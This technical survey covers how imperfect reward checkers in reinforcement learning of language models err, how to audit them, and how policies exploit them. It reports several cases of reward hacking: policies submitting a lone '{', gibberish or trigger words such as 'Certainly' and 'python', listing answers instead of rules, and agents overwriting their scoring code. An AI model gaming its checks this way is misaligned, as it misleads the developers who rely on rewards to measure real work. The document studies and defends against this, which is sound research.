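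A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi audited four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites mathematically identical to the right answer. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures within its stated scope. The audit also found that one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, a false positive that an agent could exploit.

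Test suites with few tests usually err by accepting wrong code. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) drew 16 solutions per problem from an untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted fairly well which problems' tests would reward such code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

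However, code that failed the extra tests was not always wrong. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main training runs that failed them, and only 47.6 percent contained real errors. The others failed because of flaws in the test suites. An auditor who counted every such failure as a false positive would have reported about twice as many false positives as there were.

Larger software tasks have similar gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, an agent repairs real issues in open-source projects and the projects' tests check the repair. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5 percent when it could revise its attempts. These figures are shares of tasks with at least one known gap, not false-positive rates, since a suite with one gap may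 still reject almost every wrong patch that an ordinary agent writes. But according to Zhang, the same audit examined 134 public submissions by AI models and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with gaps.

Adding tests written by a model does not reliably fix a checker. In that audit, 61.9 percent of such tests were defective and rejected the benchmark's own correct solution, so adding them replaces false positives with false negatives.

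AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong work, though with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi collect the following error rates, from which J follows by subtraction:

| Checker | Tested on | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

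The last row comes from a different test, so its J is only roughly comparable with the others, but the row does show that a learned checker can be much too strict.

A judge can also have a far higher error rate on answers designed to fool it than on ordinary wrong answers. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of worthless answer for 471 problems, including lone symbols, gibberish, and confident claims of correctness with no working. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9 percent of answers that claimed to be correct but gave an empty explanation. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model in the same family still accepted 37.8 percent of those answers, while a general model of the same size accepted none. xVerify, a small judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted at most about 1 percent of answers of any main type.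 Huang and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning creates more opportunities for the judge to be misled by an answer.

### An audit procedure

These findings suggest five sets of test cases, each of which exposes errors that the others can miss.

| Set | How to build it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good work | Reference solutions, plus correct attempts by the starting policy and by a stronger model | False-negative rate |
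| Known-bad work | Failed attempts by the starting policy, plus correct solutions with an error introduced | False-positive rate |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | The same answer in other units, notation or wording; the same program with different structure | Rejections caused by form |
| Attempts to fool the checker | Empty answers, lone symbols, claims of success, instructions to the judge, hard-coded outputs | Exploitable errors |
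| Held-back expert sample | A random selection of accepted and rejected attempts, labelled by experts who cannot see the verdicts | Errors that nobody anticipated |

Developers include the stronger model because the policy should improve during training, and Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from better models. To generate attempts to fool a test suite, developers can give an attacking model the task and the checker's verdicts and let it revise its attempts. They should report results for each type of attack separately, because an average over 13 attacks can look good even if one of them always works.

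Developers can keep estimating false negatives with little computation once training has started. Cai and colleagues have a small AI judge recheck a random sample of the answers that the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, and the judge overturns 6 of the 60 rejections it reviews. At that 10 percent rate, about 60 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, so the estimated false-negative rate is 60/(400 + 60), or 13 percent. This estimate assumes that the judge is right and that the rules accept no wrong answers, so the method cannot detect false positives.

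Finding a checker's errors requires information from outside the checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a checker that never rejects correct work. The argument compares two worlds with the same tasks, starting policy and checker. In one, everything the checker accepts is correct, while in the other, some of it is wrong. Since the checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, training runs the same way and produces the same records. An alarm based only on these records therefore goes off equally often in both. More logging does not help, because the logs would still not record the difference between the two worlds.

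People can sometimes spot a suspicious answer by reading it, but this relies on their own judgement of correctness, which the expert sample applies systematically. The experts should label a random sample of accepted work, not just answers that look suspicious, because a convincing false positive will not attract attention. If their labels later become part of the reward, the developers need a fresh sample to measure the result.

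### What 300 rejected samples can establish

Suppose a checker rejects all 300 bad attempts in an audit. If its false-positive rate is a, the chance of this result is (1 − a)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 percent when a is 1 percent. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so we can be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is at most about 1 percent.

More generally, if the checker rejects all n bad attempts, the upper bound on its rate of accepting bad attempts is roughly 3/n. A developer needs 100 bad attempts for a bound of 3 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. If the checker accepts one of the 300, the bound rises from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

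A bound of 1 percent may not be tight enough for hard tasks. If the agent succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts, a checker that accepts 1 percent of failed attempts (a) and rejects 10 percent of successful ones (b) gives 52 percent of its rewards to failures.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of this. With that much correlation, 300 attempts in groups of eight carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the bound becomes almost 5 percent. Taking one bad attempt from each of 300 tasks reduces this correlation.

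The bound applies only to bad attempts drawn from the same source as the audit sample, so it doesn't hold for a policy that searches for the checker's errors. Suppose one bad attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that the checker always accepts. The audit has only a 3 percent chance of including it. A modest training run with 256 attempts per update and 300 updates produces 76,800 attempts, so the trick would appear about eight times even if training did nothing to encourage it. But each appearance earns a reward, which makes the next one more likely. By the end of the run, most bad attempts may use the trick, and the false-positive rate on the policy's current output can approach 100 percent even though the checker hasn't changed.

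The audit can still rule out a checker that often accepts ordinary failures. Such a checker would give the policy false rewards from the start of training.

### Why a more accurate checker can train a worse agent

Huang and colleagues found that choosing the checker that scores best on a fixed set of labelled answers can fail. They had a small AI judge review answers that a rule-based checker rejected, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the combination. They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled verdicts. On the difficult answers left over by the rules, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49 to 62 percent, and its precision from 68 to 73 percent.

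| Checker used in training | Best average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules plus the original judge | 57.3 |
| Rules plus the more accurate, fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

After about 450 updates, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long run of meaningless text. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at assessing ordinary answers but also more likely to accept some worthless ones. For example, it accepted 35.0 percent of answers that opened with an unsupported claim of correctness, up from 21.7 percent before fine-tuning.

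The labelled answers used to measure a judge's accuracy are models' attempts at the problem. Almost none of them consist of a single bracket, so a judge that wrongly accepts such answers scores almost as well as one that rejects them. But this error has a large effect on training once the policy starts to produce single brackets as answers.

Measured quality was also only loosely related to training results in other comparisons. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model against two AI judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. Both judges recognised more than 90 percent of passing results, but the trained policies peaked at 0.704 and 0.871, compared with 0.900 when training used the real tests. The weaker judge had lower precision, which may explain much of the difference. Each judge was used in only one run and graded different outputs, so the comparison cannot isolate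 the cause. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved training by only 0.8 points.

A checker with known errors can also do little harm. In Zhang's experiment, training on the thin MBPP tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, yet the resulting models scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than models trained on the larger suite. The wrong programs contained ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made, and these mistakes did not become more common over 400 updates. Zhang limits this conclusion to short runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The audit correctly identified the false rewards, but its results could not be used to predict how much harm those rewards would do.

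Accuracy is still useful for ruling out poor checkers. In another result that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Among judges accurate enough to improve a policy, resistance to attack is probably a better basis for choosing than another percentage point of accuracy.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

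Knowing which attacks succeed does little to predict which ones a policy will use. Huang and colleagues found that the original judge in their experiment accepted 23.6 percent of answers made up of empty symbols, but their policy never exploited this flaw. They suspected the policy was too weak to find it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces and that the judge sometimes rewards. They therefore multiply the two rates to get a trick's *exposure*, which they scale to the number of rewarded uses expected per update:

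exposure = attempts per update × how often the policy produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a run has 256 attempts per update. A trick that makes up 2 percent of attempts and passes 61 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1 expected passes per update. One that makes up 1 percent of attempts and passes 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second trick as more dangerous, but the policy should find the first sooner.

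Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems, seven judges and 14 known tricks. The policy produced these tricks by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added the tricks to its imitation data at different rates. They measured exposure before training and then ran GRPO for 300 updates. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest production rate in only 2.

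In 24 of the runs, they also used AUROC to measure how well each score separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited trick gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score measured before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the trick | 0.937 |
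| How often the policy produces it | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers (lower accuracy counted as higher risk) | 0.379 |

Static accuracy did worse than guessing because some of the more accurate judges were easier to exploit. The fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' experiment was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but it accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems. Policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original judge, which was 93.3 percent accurate, in only one of three.

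Acceptance rate alone does nearly as well as exposure in the table, partly because most tricks were never likely to be exploited first. A more demanding test used six further runs with only two added tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would be exploited first in all six runs, and Lyu and colleagues had recorded these predictions before training.

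All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where rewards are rare and an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. A trick also has to pass more often than the policy's average attempt, or GRPO gives it a negative advantage overall. In another set of four advance predictions, the one that failed was for a trick that never spread because it passed 30 percent of the time, barely above the policy's average of 26 percent.

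The method predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second exploit with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first, so blocking the predicted exploit does not make a judge safe. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit in two runs, another took over 10 or 20 updates later than the first had.

Most of the evidence also comes from a policy that was deliberately taught the tricks. They made up about a quarter of the imitation examples in the main runs and less than 4 percent in the six further runs. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for tricks that arise without such training, or for larger models and agents with tools.

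A developer can still add the measurement to an audit by sampling the starting policy and searching its output for every trick that fooled the checker. If none appears in 4,000 samples, the production rate is at most about 0.075 percent, by the same rule as before. With 256 attempts per update, exposure is then at most 0.19, about a tenth of the lowest value at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in the main runs. A longer run or a larger batch would give a rare trick more chances to appear. The search also covers only tricks on the developer's list, and a stronger policy may invent others.

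## What wrong rewards do during training

Two checkers with the same error rates can produce very different agents. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the attempt is good or bad, so the policy can't change how often it happens. A *systematic error* depends on some property of the task or the attempt, such as a wrong entry in the answer key or the format of the answer. A systematic error is *exploitable* if it makes the checker accept bad work and the policy can learn to trigger it.

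| Kind of error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The checker reverses 10 percent of its verdicts by chance | Slower learning, and lower final accuracy if training stops early |
| Systematic, but the policy cannot trigger it | The answer key is wrong for some questions | Accuracy erodes or stops at a lower level |
| Exploitable | A judge accepts anything that contains a certain phrase | True accuracy stalls or collapses while the reward rises |

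### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a task with an exact checker, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They introduced one fault at a time into the checker, trained two models against the faulty version for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO, and measured true accuracy with the exact checker. Before training, the models answered 20.6 and 16.2 percent of problems correctly.

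| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy after training, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
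| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 updates. The formatting fault did almost no lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the mark. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

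The two trigger words had different effects because they were associated with different ways of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly solved the problem properly. Once every attempt contained the word, every attempt passed, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" began to write what looked like a program and make up its output, since they had no way to run it. Training led them to use this method in every attempt, and accuracy fell below its starting level.

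Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that the exact checker would have given the starting model's attempts containing the trigger. A negative value means the trigger usually accompanies worse work. Common trigger phrases led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive.

The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the wrong rewards harmed training. When the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, keeping only overestimates or only underestimates, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. But the trained models did worse, probably because all the errors now pushed them in the same direction.

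These faults were artificial, but policies have learned to exploit similar ones in real judges. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another, ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single run that doesn't collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

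### Why noise can be both harmless and destructive

Plesner and colleagues titled their paper *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive in the title of theirs, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Their experiments tested different kinds of noise, and each title fits the experiments in its own paper.

Plesner and colleagues reversed all the verdicts in randomly chosen groups of attempts at coding problems. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 percent reached without noise, and with 30 percent reversed, it fell by about 2 points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Results in mathematics were similar. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8 to 72.0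 percent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, and reached 75.9 percent without noise.

Reversing a group's verdicts changes every advantage A to −A. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A

With f = 40 percent, a fifth of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. At 50 percent nothing remains.

The same rate of noise does more damage when it reverses individual verdicts than when it reverses whole groups. With 10 percent noise, Plesner and colleagues' best score was 86.4 percent with individual reversals and 89.1 percent with group reversals. If all the attempts in a group of eight fail, reversing the whole group marks them all as passes, so every advantage is zero. But if each verdict has its own 10 percent chance of being reversed, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one failure is rewarded,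 and a lone rewarded failure gets the largest possible advantage.

Random noise can also cause a lasting drop in performance. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, which used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also left out clipping, and adding it back recovered about 6 points in a short test.

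Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 percent of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. More training cannot average out this error, because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time its question appears, and the model already tended to give it. The experiments with 40 percent noise should therefore not reassure a developer with a faulty answer key.

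### Leaky tests that did little harm

Persistent reward errors don't always harm performance on new problems. In Zhang's experiment, thin test suites inflated the reward but had little effect on that performance. Five pairs of runs used the same 250 tasks and the same seeds, and differed only in which tests supplied the reward. Zhang had preregistered the design, including a 1.5-point margin for a harmful difference. The upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, within that margin.

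On tasks the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger test suite, compared with 2.1 percent on other tasks. In about 12 percent of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger suite.

These errors probably failed to spread because they gave the policy nothing it could reuse. On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A mistake that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help on the next task, whereas "Certainly" worked on every problem. Doubling training to 800 updates did not increase the share of false rewards. An agent that learned to delete failing tests could reuse that method across tasks, so Zhang's result doesn't show that this behavior would also fail to spread.

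### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested a loophole that works across tasks. A model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must write a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary checker tests only whether the rule labels each train correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. The researchers' stricter checker renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule, so a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

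They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 updates, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. When the ordinary checker provided the reward, the two scores rose together until about update 250. The ordinary checker's score then kept rising while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter checker provided the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker was used in only one run, but the runs were otherwise the same, so the ordinary checker is the most likely cause of the gap.

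Existing models also used the shortcut mainly on hard problems. Across all the models tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5 nano, produced about three quarters of these shortcuts, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

### When cheating spreads

A simple calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that a share c of the attempts at a task cheat, and that cheats pass at rate q and honest attempts at rate p. In a large group, the average reward is

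m = cq + (1 − c)p

GRPO subtracts this average, so the average advantage of cheating is

q − m = (1 − c)(q − p)

and the average advantage of an honest attempt is −c(q − p). Cheating gains ground when q is greater than p, that is, when it passes more often than honest work.

Suppose that a loophole works half the time (q = 50 percent) and that 1 percent of attempts use it:

| | Easy task, p = 60% | Hard task, p = 5% |
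|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.599 | 0.0545 |
| Average advantage of cheating | −0.099 | +0.446 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | −0.20 | +1.96 |

The same loophole is harmless on the easy task, where training discourages it, but training strongly reinforces it on the hard one. Developers can therefore close the loophole, which lowers q, or start with tasks the policy can already do fairly often, which raises p.

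The calculation also suggests why cheating can stay rare for a long time and then take over. The total push towards cheating is its advantage multiplied by how often it occurs, or c(1 − c)(q − p). That push is about 25 times as large when half of the attempts cheat as when 1 percent do. The sudden split in Helff and colleagues' run fits this pattern, although the model may just have needed 250 updates to find the shortcut.

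A further test by Egashira and colleagues, in which the "python" trigger worked only some of the time, roughly supports the comparison of q with p. When the trigger worked 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 updates. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the trigger. Honest accuracy with a sound checker reaches about 90 percent in this task, so honest work can eventually pass more often than either version of the trigger. But honest accuracy started near 20 percent, so the formula predicts at least a brief early advantage for cheating in both cases. In the 50 percent runs, honest accuracy presumably improved before cheating could become common.

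### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each task separately, but a policy can carry a habit from one task to another. Suppose the policy cheats equally often on the easy and hard tasks in the table. If a fraction h of the tasks are hard, cheating has a positive average advantage when 0.45h exceeds 0.10(1 − h), that is, when more than about 18 percent of tasks are hard. Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard tasks more weight, which lowers this threshold to about 9 percent. A loophole that has a positive advantage only on a few hard tasks could therefore spread to tasks the agent can do honestly.

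The pass rates of cheating and honest attempts also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe agents that could overwrite the code that scored them. Their early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but cheating returned once the agents had learned to do it successfully. Honest skill can improve too, but only while the policy still makes enough honest attempts to learn from. The outcome therefore depends partly on which skill improves faster.

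The formula also doesn't explain how cheating begins. If c is zero, training has no cheating to reinforce, and an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" was unaffected by that trigger. Imitation data can supply the first examples. Gupta and Joshi report that two of six models began to cheat within 100 updates after learning from records, only 1.2 percent of which contained cheating.

Cheating and honest work also aren't always mutually exclusive, as "Certainly" showed. Some triggers also fail to spread when the formula predicts they will. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent of the starting model's attempts and guaranteed a pass, so it should have taken over. Instead it disappeared, and accuracy reached 89 percent. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the phrase being rare and mostly accompanying wrong answers. The model may have learned to avoid the surrounding habits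 before the phrase became common. The formula helps identify risky tasks, but it can't predict the result of a particular run.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers call random rewards like these *spurious rewards*. They favour good and bad work equally, so they should teach a policy nothing, and researchers disagree about where the gain came from.

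One explanation is the clipping rule, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. The limit still restricts how far the more likely token can fall. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned in the style of computer code, which tends to help it with mathematics.

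Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers rather than solve problems.

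A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small to have this effect, and that the gains depend on how strong the model is. They found gains in some non-Qwen models, which counts against an explanation based only on Qwen's training data. In the original experiment, though, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they do not settle which explanation is correct. Contamination has the most direct evidence for this model and benchmark, and it also fits the finding that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest. But it would not by itself explain gains elsewhere. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train several model families on random rewards, with and without clipping, and test them on problems written after the models were released.

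The dispute affects how much we can trust other results in this field. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. A developer who claims an imperfect checker worked should repeat the training with random rewards and show that the model trained with the checker does better on fresh problems.

### Remedies tested during training

Researchers have usually tested each remedy on a single kind of error. In this table, the renaming check comes from Helff and colleagues, alternation from Egashira and colleagues, and the audit correction from Moya and colleagues. The remaining figures come from Gupta and Joshi.

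| Remedy | Error in the test | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the update for known error rates | Correct answers rejected because of format | Score of 31.2, against 20.4 without correction | Needs estimated error rates; gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule-based checker |
| Ask a small model to review rejections | Correct answers that rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6 percent more time per update; may add false positives |
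| Retrain the judge on known tricks | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses seen in two datasets | Tested with one policy and one judge; new tricks still work |
| Rename the objects in the task | Lists of answers in place of rules | Gap stays near zero | Has to be designed for each kind of task |
| Alternate with a trusted scorer | Exploitable false positives | Turns a plateau into a delay, and sometimes prevents collapse | Trusted scores on 10 to 50 percent of updates |
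| Audit accepted attempts and correct the update | A checker that reads only part of the answer | 95.2 percent correct, against 2.2 percent | Trusted labels for a quarter of accepted attempts |

Corrected updates undo the average effect of random errors. With a and b as the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates, one version replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

When both error rates are 10 percent, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125, so good attempts average 1 and bad ones average 0. When both rates are 40 percent, the rewards become 3 and −2. The averages stay the same, but individual rewards are much noisier. The correction has to come after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising would otherwise cancel it.

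This method can't stop an exploit, because it gives a successful cheat and an honest success the same corrected reward. It also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates.

To harden a judge against exploits, researchers searched for short strings that made it accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. But when they searched again, they found new strings that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. Hardening makes exploits rarer and harder to find, which may be enough for a short run but less so for a long one.

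Structural checks work better where they are possible, because they remove the reason the cheat passed. For agents, this often means checking actions instead of asking a judge for an overall impression. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in simulated phone apps, compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. It matches fields such as identifiers exactly, uses an AI judge only for text whose wording can vary, and adds checks against hacking. On 450 labelled episodes, 99 percent of the runs that this checker accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for an AI judge alone. These figures come from an audit, so they don't show how accurate the checker would be against a policy trained to beat it.

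Occasional trusted scores can restore learning without removing the cheat. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one update in ten, and in most cases where learning had plateaued, it was then only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact checker for every second update. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct work. The faulty checker then passed everything and gave no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the trusted updates. Occasional trusted scores don't solve the problem if the trigger itself is harmful, as deleting a test file would be.

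Moya and colleagues use trusted labels more directly. Their model had to replace digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended correctly. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. Their correction makes the audited cheats less likely and removes any part of that change that would slow the rise in the checker's acceptance rate, so probability moves from cheats to correct answers. The model was small, and the researchers had taught it to cheat before the run. An agent whose cheats vary more would probably need more audits.

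### Signs to watch in a run

The most useful plot shows the training reward beside a trusted score on the same attempts. The trusted score can come from experts, a larger test suite or a slower checker, and it should not be part of the reward. Developers compute it at regular intervals on a random sample of the policy's current attempts. If the sample includes 200 attempts that the reward accepted, and about 90 percent of those are truly good, the standard error of that percentage is about 2 points, so a 10-point fall would be easy to detect.

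| Training reward | Trusted score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises by a similar amount | The policy is learning the task |
| Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Random errors, rejected good work or too small a learning rate |
| Stays higher by a steady amount | Rises | False positives that the policy is not exploiting, as with Zhang's tests |
| Reaches its maximum | Levels off | A cheat that can accompany honest work |
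| Rises | Falls | A cheat that is replacing honest work |

A reward that tracks correctness early in a run may stop doing so later. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, 30 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, and correctness rose for a while before it fell. The checks therefore have to continue until training ends. Developers should also plot easy and hard tasks separately, because a cheat that increases reward only on hard tasks may not be visible in the average.

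Developers can spot some warning signs without trusted labels. They can track the most common opening phrases, the share of empty or very short answers, and the share of groups in which every attempt passes. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read the attempts, although honest learning can also raise the share of groups in which every attempt passes. A drop in visible cheating does not show that a run is safe, since the agents that overwrote their scoring code also cheated less for a while before they succeeded.

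If the two scores diverge, the safest response is to stop training, repair the checker and restart from a checkpoint saved before they diverged. If training continues from the latest checkpoint, the model may keep the habit, as happened in most of Egashira and colleagues' runs with a trusted scorer.

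## Keeping the feedback valid as the agent changes

A checker needs repeated repair, because training keeps changing the outputs it has to score. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between responses that the starting model wrote. Suppose the starting model's briefings cite two to six sources, and raters prefer the ones with more. The reward model learns that more sources are better, which is true of the briefings in its data. A policy trained on the reward model's scores may then cite forty sources, most of them irrelevant, even though raters never compared briefings like that.

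*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more comparisons of the same kind don't solve this. A reward model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, and its errors can be large on responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because those responses hardly affect the average error in training. Even with unlimited data, the best reward model for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's.

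### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimization can go before true quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

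They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n selection*, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score is zero, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(A − Bd)

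reinforcement learning: R = d(A − B log d)

The constants A and B vary with the method and the proxy. A larger B makes quality start to fall sooner, and larger proxies had a smaller B.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where n is the number of samples and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose A = 1 and B = 0.2. True quality is then d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero. This happens at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 2.5² = 6.25 nats.

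| Samples per prompt | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n is unlikely to do much harm. Anything from 100 to 60,000 samples gives more than 90 percent of the peak, and drawing 200 billion is impractical. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance.

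Gao and colleagues link the two constants, A and B, to different faults in the proxy. Part of a high proxy score is noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, and both are normally distributed and independent, true quality rises on average by 75 percent of the rise in the proxy score. Noise of this kind lowers A, but it can't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and therefore B, mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

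"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a best-of-n formula that was chosen using results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The gold-model scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the models are old, each task required only a single response to an instruction, and the gold model can't be misled in the ways that people can.

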